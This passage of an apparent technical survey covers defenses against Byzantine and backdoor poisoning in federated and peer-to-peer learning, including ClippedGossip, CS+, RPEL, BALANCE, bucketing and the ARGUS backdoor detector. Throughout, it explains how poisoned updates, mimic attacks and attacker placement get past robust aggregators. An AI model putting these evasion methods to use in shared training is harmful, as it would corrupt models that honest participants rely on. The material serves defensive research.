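or, strictly, its expected value. Here δ_i is the total weight that node i gives to bad neighbors. In the example, the formula gives a τ of about 0.45. But a node can't calculate it without knowing which of its neighbors are honest, and a node that knew this could simply ignore the others. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, raise this objection and add that it is unclear what happens when a node clips too little.

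In practice, He and colleagues set the threshold τ from the distances to a node's closest neighbors. They report that this worked well in all their experiments and that small changes in τ made little difference, but their proof doesn't cover this way of setting τ. Gaucher and coauthors (2024) derive thresholds that nodes can calculate, but they analyze only the averaging of fixed values, not training.

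The proof does show how the network's topology matters. In one round, the honest nodes' typical distance from their average changes by a factor of at most

1 − γ + c√δ_max

γ is the spectral gap, the fraction by which a round of plain averaging among honest nodes is sure to shrink that distance. δ_max is the largest weight that any honest node gives to bad neighbors, and c is a constant that the paper doesn't specify. The guarantee is useful only if γ is greater than c√δ_max. The error left after training is proportional to δ_max/γ² and to the heterogeneity of the honest nodes' data, so halving the spectral gap quadruples it.

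According to He and colleagues, a γ of 0.35 and a δ_max of 10% are a safe combination. By their formula, this holds only if c is at most about 1.1, but Gaucher and colleagues' 2025 paper on breakdown points describes the corresponding constant as large. The networks in He and colleagues' main attack tests had gaps of only 0.084 and 0.131, so the proof probably doesn't cover those tests. ClippedGossip still did better in them than the other rules against four kinds of attack.

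### One bad node that no rule can defeat

He and colleagues also use a dumbbell to prove that some networks are beyond help. Take two groups, A and B, with 100 nodes each. One link joins them, and a single bad node has one link to each group. Every honest node holds a 0 or a 1, and the honest nodes want to find their average. All nodes in A hold 0. Now consider two cases:

- All nodes in B also hold 0, so the true average is 0. The bad node pretends to be the entrance to another group of 100 nodes, all holding 1.
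- All nodes in B hold 1, so the true average is 0.5. The bad node pretends to be the entrance to a group of 100 nodes that hold 0.

In both cases, group A appears to have one neighboring group of zeros and one of ones, so it must give the same answer. That answer is wrong by 0.25 or more in at least one of the cases. The bad node is one of 201 and controls two of the network's 9,903 links. Every node in A has at least 99 honest neighbors, but this doesn't help because all the information from outside A comes through two links, one of which the bad node controls.

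Lie He and colleagues recommend adding random links between nodes. In their dumbbell-shaped test network, one extra link between the two halves raised the spectral gap from 0.015 to 0.029, and ClippedGossip then learned faster. Even with the extra link, the trimmed mean and the geometric median stayed at 50% accuracy until nodes also averaged incoming models in random batches before applying the rule.

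### Averaging differences instead of models

Gaucher and colleagues' 2025 framework turns ClippedGossip into one member of a family. Every node updates its model by

new x_i = x_i − η × F(the differences x_i − x_j, with weights w_ij)

where η is a step size and F is a robust substitute for a weighted sum. If F were the plain sum, this would be ordinary averaging between neighbors, which leaves the network's average unchanged when w_ij equals w_ji. A rule that takes a robust average of the models themselves lacks this property. In a sparse network with heterogeneous data, it drifts away from the true average even if it handles the bad models well.

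The framework requires F to stay close to the sum over honest neighbors:

‖F − Σ_(honest j) w_ij (x_i − x_j)‖² ≤ ρ × b × Σ_(honest j) w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖²

Here b is an upper limit on the total weight of bad neighbors around any honest node, and ρ measures the quality of the rule, where lower is better. If a node's honest neighbors all agree with it, the right-hand side is zero, so bad neighbors can't move it.

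Gaucher and colleagues call their practical rule CS+, for "clipped sum". If all links have a weight of 1, each node sorts the differences by length and shortens any that are longer than the 2b-th longest to that length. Suppose a node has six neighbors and b is 1. The honest differences have lengths 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the bad one has length 95. The second-longest is 0.4, so the node shortens the bad difference to 0.4.

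The rule works because at most b of the 2b longest differences come from bad neighbors. At least b honest differences are therefore as long as the threshold, and no bad neighbor can shift the average more than those honest ones do. The rule requires the value of b but not the identities of the bad neighbors. Gaucher and colleagues prove that CS+ has a ρ of 2. Dropping the b longest differences gives 4, and so does ClippedGossip, even with its ideal threshold. They also describe a clipping rule with a ρ of 1, the best possible value, but it again requires knowing which neighbors are honest. Whether a usable rule can reach 1 is an open question.

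### How many bad neighbors a network can tolerate

The framework's main result is a condition under which one exchange brings the honest models closer, on average, to where their average was before it:

2ρb ≤ μ_min

If the two sides are equal, the theorem guarantees only that the models don't get further away. μ_min is a lower limit on the algebraic connectivity of the honest graph, the network without its bad nodes. This connectivity is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with each node's total link weight on the diagonal, −w_ij for each link, and zeros elsewhere. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero. The connectivity is also zero if the graph is in separate pieces, and it is small if cutting a few links would split the graph into two large parts.

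In a complete graph, where every node has a link of weight 1 to every other, the connectivity equals the number of honest nodes and b is the number of bad ones. With a ρ of 1, there must be more than twice as many honest nodes as bad ones, so fewer than a third of all nodes can be bad. This is the classic limit from the Byzantine generals problem. It is lower than the limit of one-half with a server because bad nodes can send different messages to different nodes. With CS+, the limit is one-fifth.

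Sparse networks do much worse. A ring of ten honest nodes has a connectivity of only 0.38. If each node also has one bad neighbor, 2ρb is at least 2, more than five times the connectivity. The table shows the effect of linking ten honest nodes in a circle to more of their nearest neighbors. The last two columns give the largest number of bad neighbors per node for which an exchange is sure to help.

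| Honest neighbors per node | Connectivity | Bad neighbors, ρ = 1 | Bad neighbors, CS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.38 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 (complete) | 10 | 4 | 2 |

A node with four honest neighbors and one bad one has an honest majority but still no guarantee. Larger rings are worse, since a ring of 100 nodes has a connectivity of 0.004.

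An older measure of a network's resistance, r-robustness, leads to a similar conclusion. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies it to groups of language models that exchange answers. A graph is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbors outside its own group. If every node ignores up to k neighbors, as happens when nodes trim extreme values, an r-robust graph is still (r − k)-robust. Greater robustness requires more links. A ring, for example, is only 1-robust, so it can lose all its robustness when each node ignores a single neighbor.

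Gaucher and colleagues also prove a converse. If μ_min is no more than 2b, then for any algorithm there is a network with at least that connectivity, and with no more than weight b of bad neighbors around any honest node, on which an exchange fails to bring the honest models closer to their average. This is true however many honest neighbors each node has. Connectivity and b alone therefore can't support a better guarantee, though a measure that captured more of the network's structure might. The theorem doesn't show that every network over the limit fails, or that the ring of ten does.

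The condition is less strict than those in earlier guarantees. For an older rule called IOS, the proof requires 8b√H to be at most μ_min, where H is the number of honest nodes. In a complete network with 100 honest nodes, that allows one bad node, whereas CS+ allows 24.

Repeated exchanges introduce another problem, because each one lets bad nodes shift the honest average a little. In a complete graph with ten honest nodes and one bad one, a single exchange with CS+ cuts the squared error to at most 40% of what it was. After many exchanges the honest models agree, but the proven upper limit on the squared error of the value they agree on is 4.4 times their original variance.

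To test the rules, Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that finds the weakest division in the graph of honest nodes and pushes the nodes on either side in opposite directions. On handwritten digits, it damaged ClippedGossip, IOS and the rule that drops the largest differences more than the Dissensus attack did. CS+ was highly resistant to all the attacks, though none of them was a backdoor.

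### Random peers instead of a dense network

The need for dense networks seriously limits scaling. El Mrini and colleagues note that if 10,000 of 100,000 nodes are bad and could be anywhere, a fixed network needs more than 20,000 links per node to be safe. In their alternative, Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), nodes have no fixed neighbors. In each round, every node requests models from s other nodes chosen at random and combines them with its own, using a robust aggregator of the kind a server would use.

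A bad node can send its model only to nodes that request it, so it can't reach every node in every round. The number of bad models in a sample varies by chance. The worst case, b̂, is the largest number that any honest node draws in any round of training. As long as b̂ is less than half of the s + 1 models that a node combines, every honest node has an honest majority in every round.

El Mrini and colleagues prove that the sample size s has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In a simulation of 100,000 nodes, 10% of them bad, samples of 30 gave every honest node an honest majority in all 200 rounds. The average sample contains only three bad nodes, but by the binomial formula there is still about a 6% chance that at least one of the 18 million samples has a bad majority.

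This simulation counted only who met whom. The largest of the main training experiments had 100 nodes, ten of them bad, and each node sampled 15 peers. In the worst case, seven of a node's 16 models could be expected to be bad, but the networks still learned handwritten digits with very high accuracy under three attacks. With more than ten bad nodes, more than half of the models in the worst case would have been bad. On color photographs, 20 nodes that sampled six peers did as well as nodes that contacted all 19, reaching close to 75% accuracy. RPEL also did better than robust rules on fixed networks with the same number of links, especially when links were few.

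RPEL requires that any node can reach any other about equally easily. That is reasonable on the internet, but not for sensors with short-range radios or hospitals that have agreements with only a few partners. Random sampling keeps an attacker from choosing an influential position, because no node is a hub. But it also removes the protection of distance, so if a backdoor gets past the aggregator, every honest node is at most one request away from its source. An attacker with many fake identities would also appear in more samples.

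A method can also do without many honest neighbors if it assumes a weaker attacker. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization*, consider nodes that have corrupted data but follow the protocol. Their method gives a node a lower learning rate if its gradients look suspicious, so its bad data have less effect on the model it passes on. They prove that, under certain conditions, the result is eventually as accurate as training on the normal nodes alone, without requiring each node to have enough normal neighbors. The method does not protect against a Byzantine node, which can ignore its assigned learning rate.

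### Accepting only similar models

Fang and colleagues' rule, BALANCE, needs neither a dense network nor an estimate of b. A node compares each neighbor's model with its own, and accepts it only if

‖x_i − x_j‖ ≤ γ × e^(−κt/T) × ‖x_i‖

where t is the current round, T is the total number of rounds, and γ is now a tolerance that the operator sets, not the spectral gap. The node then averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own. By default γ is 0.3, κ is 1, and the node's own model gets half the weight. A neighbor's model may therefore differ from the node's own by up to 30% of its length at the start of training and 11% at the end. The limit tightens because honest models should become more alike.

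The researchers report that BALANCE did better than eight other rules in tests covering five datasets, nine attacks and 12 networks. They also prove that each honest node's model gets close to a good solution, however many of its neighbors are bad, provided that the honest nodes are connected and draw their data from the same source. But the error that the proof allows shrinks as a node gives its neighbors less weight, and is smallest when the node ignores them completely. The proof therefore limits the harm that neighbors can do, but doesn't show that averaging with them improves a node's model.

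The tests behind these results kept the attackers in fixed positions that were not chosen to maximize damage. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated the experiment on two of the networks, each with 20 nodes and four attackers, but moved the attackers to the positions with the highest exposure scores. They used a backdoor attack and measured its average success among honest nodes.

| Network | Original positions | Positions chosen by exposure score |
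|---|---|---|
| Random links | 39.2% | 99.8% |
| Ring | 16.0% | 82.4% |

The only change was which four nodes were malicious. Gabrielli and Tolomei also found that the backdoor could succeed more often under BALANCE than under plain averaging. They suggest that the filter can increase the influence of poisoned models that stay within the limit. A backdoored model that behaves normally on ordinary inputs may well be close enough to pass, and if the filter rejects some honest neighbors, the poisoned model's share of the average increases.

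However, this test used much looser settings than Fang and colleagues' defaults. Gabrielli and Tolomei set γ to 1.5 and κ to 0.5 and gave accepted neighbors 75% of the weight. With these settings, the limit falls from 150% of the node's own length to 91% over training, and for the first four-fifths of training a node would have accepted a model made up entirely of zeros. The test is good evidence that the attackers' positions can decide whether a defense looks strong, but it provides little evidence of how BALANCE performs at its default settings. The ring is also an extreme case, because any two bad nodes that aren't next to each other split the honest nodes into two disconnected groups, which breaks an assumption of BALANCE's proof.

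### Clipping neighbors more than oneself

Syros and colleagues designed a defense specifically against backdoors. They began with a standard defense, in which each node shortens any update, including its own, that exceeds a maximum length. An update here is the change in a model since the last round, whereas ClippedGossip shortens the difference between two models. They tested the standard defense on a small-world network of 60 nodes, 10% of which were bad and well connected.

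No single limit stopped the backdoor while preserving accuracy. At 0.05, the models didn't learn. At 0.25, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 40%, but accuracy also fell sharply. At 0.5 and 1, accuracy was better, but the backdoor worked almost as well as with no defense. A limit low enough to stop the attackers also stopped nodes from learning from their own data. The trimmed mean, with one value dropped at each end, left the backdoor's success rate at 100%.

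Syros and colleagues therefore used two limits, 0.1 for each neighbor's update and 1 for the node's own. After 200 rounds, the backdoor's success rate was zero and accuracy was 96%. Nodes in this network have 12 neighbors on average, so all the neighbors together can contribute a change of at most about 1.2, slightly more than the node's own limit. Two bad neighbors can contribute at most 0.2. The attackers scaled their updates tenfold, but scaling an update beyond the limit has no effect. The defense also worked when the nodes' data differed, although the models learned more slowly.

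The researchers found the values 0.1 and 1 by trial and error. There is no reason to expect them to suit another model, because the length of an honest update depends on the number of weights, the learning rate and the stage of training. An operator can measure how much a limit reduces accuracy, but can't measure how well it stops a backdoor with an unknown trigger. Tuning for accuracy alone would favor a high limit, which is less safe.

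On color photographs, the nodes' models needed about 50 rounds to reach a common starting point from which accuracy could improve, and strict clipping could prevent them from getting there. Syros and colleagues therefore switched clipping on only after this phase. The defense still contained the attack within 200 rounds, though lower clipping limits reduced accuracy more. But the attack was mild, since the malicious nodes poisoned only 0.5% of their examples and did not scale up their updates. An attacker who knew about the defense could send large updates while clipping was off and, once it was on, send updates of the maximum permitted length that served only the backdoor. Syros and colleagues left such attackers for future work.

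## Telling poison from rare honest data

Suppose ten hospitals train a model together, and only one treats patients with a certain rare disease. For the weight that matters most in recognizing the disease, nine hospitals send a change of 0 and the tenth sends 10. The tenth hospital's update is honest and contains information no other hospital can supply, but robust aggregators discount outliers like it. Averaging combines rare knowledge and poison in the same way, which is why Sakarvadia and colleagues could use a backdoor to stand in for rare knowledge.

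### Why the updates alone can't settle it

The server has nine 0s and one 10, and knows that at most one hospital is bad. It wants the average of the honest updates. Two explanations fit the numbers:

- The hospital that sent 10 is bad. The nine honest updates are all 0, so the right answer is 0.
- The hospital that sent 10 is honest, and one of those that sent 0 is bad. The honest updates are eight 0s and a 10, so the right answer is 10/9, or about 1.11.

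Any rule that uses only the updates must give the same answer under both explanations. An answer halfway between the two correct ones is off by 0.56 under either explanation, and any other answer is off by more under one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the expected errors under the two explanations still add up to at least 1.11.

Common rules such as the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all return 0 rather than a compromise value. Every rule that meets the definition of robustness by Allouah and colleagues must also return 0, as in the earlier example with four 0s and a 1. The guarantee therefore requires a rule to ignore the data from the hospital with the rare disease, because that data might be poisoned.

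The argument has four premises, and a defender who wants a better result has to make one of them false:

1. The server knows nothing about the nodes except their updates.
2. Any node could be the bad one.
3. A bad node can send exactly what an honest node with unusual data would send.
4. The goal is the average of all honest updates, however unusual some of them are.

### The floor under the error

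Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, extend the argument from one round to a whole training run. In their proof, the model is a single weight x. For most nodes the error is (μ/2)x², which is lowest at 0. For a share δ of the nodes it is (μ/2)x² − (ζ/√δ)x, which is lowest at a different value. If those nodes are honest, the best shared value is ζ√δ/μ. If they are bad and only pretend to have such data, it is 0. The algorithm receives the same information in both situations, so it ends at the same x, however long it runs. In at least one of them,

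squared length of the average honest gradient ≥ δζ²/4

A fully trained model would have a gradient of zero. ζ² is a limit on heterogeneity, the average squared distance between an honest node's gradient and the average honest gradient. For the ten hospitals, δ is 0.1 and ζ² is 10, so the floor is 0.25, which means a gradient of 0.5. This is slightly below 0.56 because the proof assumes that every node is honest if the outlier is, which makes the right answer 1 instead of 1.11.

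Momentum doesn't lower this floor, because ζ² reflects lasting differences between hospitals, not chance errors.

Allouah and colleagues write the floor as a multiple of (f/n)G², where G² is the limit on heterogeneity, and prove how close an algorithm can get to it. After T rounds of gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule, the squared gradient is at most

4κG² + 4L × (starting error − lowest possible error) / T

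L limits how quickly the gradient can change. More training removes the second term but not the first. κ is at least f/(n − 2f), which is 1/8 when one of ten nodes is bad, so the first term is zero only if G is zero. A rule whose κ is close to that minimum is within a constant factor of the best possible.

These results assume one fixed limit on heterogeneity for every possible model. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) shows that this is too crude even for simple regression. In one of its experiments, each honest node held a single, distinct data point, and training succeeded, which existing theory couldn't explain. The paper replaces the fixed limit G² with G² + B² × (squared length of the average honest gradient), so the limit grows with the gradient. The resulting bounds fit the experiments better, but the G² part of the floor remains.

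### Information that would settle it

A trusted dataset would make the first premise false, because the server could apply the tenth hospital's update and check whether the model now recognizes the disease. But that check requires verified cases, and only the tenth hospital has any. Without them, a trusted dataset can make the problem worse. Under FLTrust, the server's own update would be 0 for this weight, so an update that changed only this weight would be at right angles to the server's and receive a trust score of 0.

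Testing the model on ordinary patients is easier and can show whether the update harms them. This can catch a crude attack but not a backdoor. The server could also search the model for a hidden trigger, though such searches sometimes flag a genuine rare feature as a trigger.

A node's history can reveal that it is malicious only if the node behaves inconsistently. In the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues, the bad nodes behave in every round as if they had unusual data, so their records look the same as those of honest nodes whose data really is unusual.

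A second hospital with the same disease would help more. Suppose that two hospitals send 10, eight send 0, and still at most one is bad. At least one of the two that sent 10 must be honest, so the server can rule out 0. The correct answer is 1.11 if one of the 10s is bad and 2.22 if one of the 0s is, so the unavoidable error is still 0.56. The trimmed mean now returns 1.25, while the median and Krum still return 0. In general, f bad nodes can fake any pattern that appears in the data of only f honest nodes.

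Karimireddy and colleagues also found a way around this problem that needs no outside information. If a model is large enough to fit every honest node's data, all the honest gradients shrink to zero near the end of training, and an attacker who keeps sending large gradients stands out. G is then zero in the more flexible limit, and they prove that training reaches the best model if B² is less than 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregator.

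The ten hospitals are far from meeting this condition. If only one of them still has anything to learn, B² is 9. With a δ of 0.1, the proof requires B² to be below 1/6, even if c is only 1. Adding hospitals wouldn't help, because with n hospitals B² is n − 1, while the limit for a single bad node is n/60. So the escape may work when honest nodes' data partly overlap, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a node whose data no other node shares.

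### Robust rules can fail with no attacker present

Krum and the median are designed to pick a typical update, but when nodes' data differ enough, no update is typical. If five nodes send 1 and four send −1, the average is 0.11, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1, just as they would if the four nodes had sent nothing.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested several rules for combining updates from 20 nodes, all honest. They used images of handwritten digits, made each digit rarer than the one before, and split the images among the nodes by digit. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and the median reached 80.4%. According to the researchers, the models with low scores had learned only the two or three most common digits. When every node had a similar mix of digits, all the rules scored at least 97.7%. Using more images at a time makes a node's gradients less noisy, but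 that doesn't help here because the node's images still lack most of the digits.

An attacker can produce the same effect on balanced data. In the mimic attack, all the bad nodes copy the update of one honest node. No filter can remove the copies without also removing the original, and the copies make that node's data look far more common than it is. With five bad nodes among 25, where each honest node held only some of the digits, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while plain averaging reached 92.7%.

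### Mixing updates before combining them

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy, which makes the updates more alike before the server applies the robust rule. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, averages each group, and applies the rule to those averages. Suppose six nodes send 0 and four send 1. The average is 0.4, but the median is 0. If the server first averages random pairs, the median of the five results is 0.5 in 95% of the possible pairings.

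The table shows accuracy in percent with and without bucketing in pairs. The columns for rare digits show results with no attacker, and the columns for the mimic attack show results on balanced data.

| Rule | Rare digits | Rare digits, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
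| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Centered clipping works almost as well without bucketing, since it shortens an unusual update instead of discarding it. Bucketing greatly improves the other robust rules, but one bad update corrupts its whole group, so grouping updates in pairs can double the share of bad inputs. With three bad nodes among ten, three of the five pairs could be bad.

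Allouah and colleagues object that random grouping makes the result depend on luck. They propose nearest-neighbor mixing instead, in which the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies the robust rule. With the same six 0s and four 1s, and f = 1, each 0 becomes 3/9 and each 1 becomes 4/9. The median is now 0.33, much closer to 0.4 than before. The method takes about as much computation as Krum.

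They prove that mixing changes a rule's κ to at most

8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1)

This is a large improvement when bad nodes are rare. With constants included, the proven κ of the median falls from 4.1 to 0.41 when one node in 100 is bad, but rises from 5.1 to 5.4 when one in ten is. The theorem therefore guarantees no improvement at the contamination rates that most experiments use.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Allouah and colleagues trained seventeen nodes, four of them bad, to recognize handwritten digits from very different data, and tried five attacks on each combination. The table shows percent accuracy under the most damaging attack for each. With no bad nodes, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

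| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |

Each figure is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, which overstates how well all the methods perform. Even so, the best combination's accuracy is 19 points lower than that of training without an attack.

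With either method, the update from the hospital with the rare disease still has no effect on the median. Bucketing in pairs turns the update into a 5 among four 0s, so the median is 0. Nearest-neighbor mixing turns it into 1.11, which is the right answer if the hospital is honest, but the other nine values are still 0, so the median is also 0.

### When plain averaging does better

In several of these tests, plain averaging did better than most of the robust rules. Peng and colleagues show that in peer-to-peer networks this can happen even with a poisoned node, if that node trains on wrong labels but otherwise follows the protocol. In their first example, ten nodes learn to recognize handwritten digits, and each node has images of only one digit. One node's labels are flipped, so digit b is labeled 9 − b.

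In one experiment on a "fan" graph, plain averaging under Metropolis weights was more accurate than all five robust rules tested: the trimmed mean, centered clipping, ClippedGossip, FABA and IOS. FABA repeatedly discards the model furthest from the average, and IOS is a version of FABA that uses the mixing weights.

In the fan, the nine honest nodes form a line, and the poisoned node is linked to each of them. Each honest node has learned unique information about its digit, so its neighbors' robust rules treat that information as an outlier and can filter it out at every step along the line. Plain averaging lets the information spread. The poisoned node even helps, because it averages correctly and so carries information between distant parts of the line.

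The Metropolis weights give every link to the poisoned node a weight of 1/10, so its long-run influence is 10%, no more than its share of the network. If nodes weighted all models equally, the poisoned node's ten-fold reach would raise its influence to 23%.

The theory compares the global contamination rate with the local one, which here is the largest share of poisoned models among those that any honest node combines, including its own. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest node's gradient and the average honest gradient, and A the largest distance between a poisoned node's gradient and that average. When the honest nodes' data differ so much that A and ξ are about equal, the squared gradient left after long training is of the order of

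- (global rate)² × ξ² for plain averaging
- (local rate)² × ξ² for the best robust rules of the kind the theorem covers.

In the fan, the global rate is 1/10 and the local rate is 1/3, because a node at the end of the line combines only three models. The robust rules' error is therefore about 11 times as large, leaving constants aside. Peng and colleagues conclude that plain averaging can win on sufficiently heterogeneous data under any of three conditions:

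- The global contamination rate is lower than the local one.
- The honest nodes would be disconnected without the poisoned ones.
- The honest nodes have few links to one another, and the local contamination rate is high.

The proof for the robust rules applies the hospital argument to a graph. Four honest nodes are all linked to one another, and each also has two poisoned neighbors. In the first case, the honest nodes all have label 1 and the poisoned ones have label 2. In the second, two of the honest nodes have label 2 and every other node has label 1. Either way, each honest node combines four label-1 models and two label-2 models. To resist the poison in the first case, the rule has to follow the four, so in the second case it ignores half of the honest data.

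The researchers tested one ten-node network per condition, with one node poisoned. They used the digits and an image dataset with 100 categories. When the nodes had similar data, robust rules matched or beat plain averaging. When each node had its own categories, plain averaging was the best method in the fan and in a line that the poisoned node cut in two. In a denser network, where the rates were 1/10 and 1/9, it was only among the best, and on a harder dataset the geometric median slightly beat it. The theorem compares worst cases, so it doesn't predict which method will win on every network. Its lower bound covers only rules that return the majority's model whenever a majority agrees exactly, which excludes centered clipping and ClippedGossip.

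The result depends on A being finite, which Peng and colleagues call the assumption of bounded disturbance. The assumption holds for the simple classifier in their first example because a wrong label can change a gradient only by a limited amount. They also measured A during training and found that it stayed limited in the larger network. A Byzantine node's disturbance has no such limit. The poisoned nodes in these tests tried only to lower accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. The result suits a group of hospitals that trust one another's software but not the accuracy of one another's records.

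### Filters that spare badly served nodes

Networks that can't rule out altered updates need a filter, and the nodes it rejects are often the ones the model already serves worst. *FUSE* (2026) measured this in a form of federated learning that gives more weight to nodes where the model still makes large errors. A filter based on the length of updates rejected 22.2% to 35.7% of the honest updates from the worst-served fifth of nodes, and up to 91.7% under the most damaging attack. It caught only 61.1% to 68.6% of the bad updates.

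The paper's own filter uses a geometric measure that barely changes when the fairness weighting scales an update up. It rejected at most 9.7% of the honest updates from the worst-served fifth and caught 85.7% to 99.8% of the bad ones, except on a set of news articles, where it couldn't pick out the attack by Baruch and colleagues. That attack keeps bad updates within the normal spread of honest ones. It was also the mildest attack tested and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

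An attacker can also harm a minority with an update that looks ordinary. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that make a model less fair to some groups while keeping its overall accuracy almost unchanged. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean miss these attacks because they compare distances, and the malicious updates are not unusually far from the others. The proposed defense weights each update by a fairness score instead of by distance. It catches only the kinds of unfairness that the score measures, so a group left out of the score, such as the patients with the rare disease, would still have no protection.

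## Detecting backdoors in the models that neighbors send

Robust aggregators limit how far a bad update can move the average, but they don't test whether a model contains a backdoor. A poisoned model that stays close to the honest ones therefore keeps most of its weight in every round. A detector is meant to identify the poisoned model so that the receiver can leave it out of the average and eventually stop accepting models from its sender. Mistakenly rejecting an honest model does more harm than clipping it, though, because rejection removes the model's whole contribution and clipping only weakens it.

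A backdoor can still spread when honest nodes catch most of the poisoned models. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas and colleagues trained photo classifiers on 16 nodes, each with three neighbors, and made one node an attacker. Without a defense, the backdoor's average success rate passed 60% among honest nodes and 80% among the attacker's direct neighbors. The researchers then had honest nodes reject a fixed share of the attacker's models. Rejecting half of them still left an average success rate of 55%, and rejecting three-quarters left 34%.

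### Detectors on a central server

The first detectors for this kind of training ran on the server of a federated system, which receives every update and can look for outliers. FLAME, from 2022, groups updates by direction and discards the minority groups. It then clips the remaining updates and adds random noise to remove any backdoor it missed. FoolsGold, from 2020, compares the nodes' past updates and gives less weight to nodes whose updates have been too similar, because fake identities run by one attacker tend to push the model in the same direction.

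Attackers learned to imitate honest updates. Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) show in *Defending the Edge* that malicious updates can fall inside the honest cluster, where grouping can't separate them. Their detector, FeRA, looks for models that are too consistent. A backdoor has to keep working over hundreds of rounds while the server averages it with honest updates, so, they observed, the internal representations of attackers' models vary less than those of honest ones. FeRA measures this variation on 64 images held by the server, and separately flags unusually large updates. In tests with six datasets and nine attacks, it cut the backdoor's average success rate to about 1.67% when the nodes' data differed.

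In BaFFLe and CrowdGuard, nodes test models on their own data and vote on whether to accept them. The votes give the server evidence from data it can't see, but Biswas and colleagues point out that both systems still need a server to organize the voting.

Most of these methods also need to see all the updates. Among 100 updates, three that point the same way may form a visible cluster. A node with three neighbors has only three models to compare, and one may look unusual only because its sender's data is different. *BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) tested such detectors with each node running one on its own neighborhood. It compared eight methods designed for servers and five designed for peer-to-peer networks, including BALANCE, by default on 20 nodes with ten neighbors each. With a server, the best methods, among them FLAME and Multi-Krum, held the backdoor's success rate to 16–21%.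 Without a server, the paper reports that both groups failed with as few as 15% of nodes malicious, especially when the nodes' data differed. Its measure is strict because it uses the result for the worst-affected honest node instead of the average.

### ARGUS: comparing reconstructed triggers

A peer-to-peer network has one advantage that these methods don't use. All of an attacker's neighbors receive its model, so they can examine it separately and compare what they find. ARGUS, the detector that Biswas and colleagues built for image classifiers, works this way. When a node receives a neighbor's model, it does the following:

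1. **Search for a trigger.** For each category, the node works out which small change to its own images would make the model assign them to that category. It starts from the pixels that affect the answer most and adjusts them over a few steps. It needs no more than one image per category.
2. **Flag the model.** If the best candidate works on more than half of the test images, the node suspects a backdoor.
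3. **Ask the sender's other neighbors.** Each replies with the trigger it found in the sender's model, or says that it found nothing suspicious.
4. **Reject on agreement.** The node rejects the model if enough of the others found a similar trigger. In most of the tests, one was enough.
5. **Evict repeat offenders.** After two confirmed rejections in a row, the node ignores the sender's models. If it confirms another rejection within the next three rounds, it ejects the sender permanently.

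The comparison is necessary because the search often flags honest models. Suppose most of a node's photographs show ships. Honest training on them pushes the model toward the answer "ship", so a neighbor can easily find a small change that makes the model label the neighbor's own pictures as ships. But which pixels work depends on those pictures, so another neighbor will find a different, random-looking scatter of pixels. If the sender has planted a backdoor triggered by, say, a square in the bottom right corner, the model responds to that square whatever pictures a neighbor uses, so both neighbors' searches lead to the same corner.

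To compare two triggers, ARGUS keeps roughly the strongest 5% of pixels in each and calculates their structural similarity. This is a standard measure of how alike two images look, and it equals 1 for identical images. The similarity threshold comes from a simulation that needs neither training data nor knowledge of the trigger. The researchers generated 10,000 pairs of random, smooth patterns and chose the value that only 1% of the pairs exceeded, which was 0.42 for images 32 pixels wide.

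In one test on very different data, nodes that didn't use the comparison rejected 82% of the models they received. The backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy was 13 points lower than with a perfect detector. Adding the comparison cut the rejection rate to 14%, close to the attackers' share of the network (two of 16 nodes).

Requiring several rejections before eviction protects honest nodes further. In the tests on color photographs, a node wrongly rejected an honest model 1.1% of the time and correctly rejected a malicious one 80% of the time. If errors in different rounds are independent, the chance that a series of rejections leading to eviction starts in a given round is

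- 0.011² × (1 − 0.989³), or about 4 in a million, for an honest neighbor
- 0.8² × (1 − 0.2³), or about 63%, for an attacker.

Errors in successive rounds were somewhat correlated, but the researchers calculate that the chance of a wrong decision about a neighbor over 50 rounds stays below 1%. The one intended exception is an honest node that absorbed the backdoor before its neighbors caught the attacker. It may also be permanently excluded, because it would otherwise keep spreading the backdoor.

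### How well ARGUS works

The table shows the backdoor's average success rate among honest nodes, in percent, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets. Two of the 16 nodes were attackers, and each figure is an average of three runs. The perfect detector is given the attackers' identities.

| Images | No defense | Two clipping limits | Multi-Krum | ARGUS | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
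| Color photographs, very different data | 78.0 (35.3) | 29.3 (31.0) | 17.8 (41.5) | 6.9 (45.6) | 0.1 (48.4) |
| Color photographs, moderately different data | 72.4 (43.2) | 24.9 (38.4) | 15.1 (47.4) | 1.7 (53.3) | 0.1 (54.7) |
| Handwritten characters | 99.8 (69.4) | 57.7 (68.0) | 0.0 (73.2) | 0.0 (72.8) | 0.0 (73.5) |
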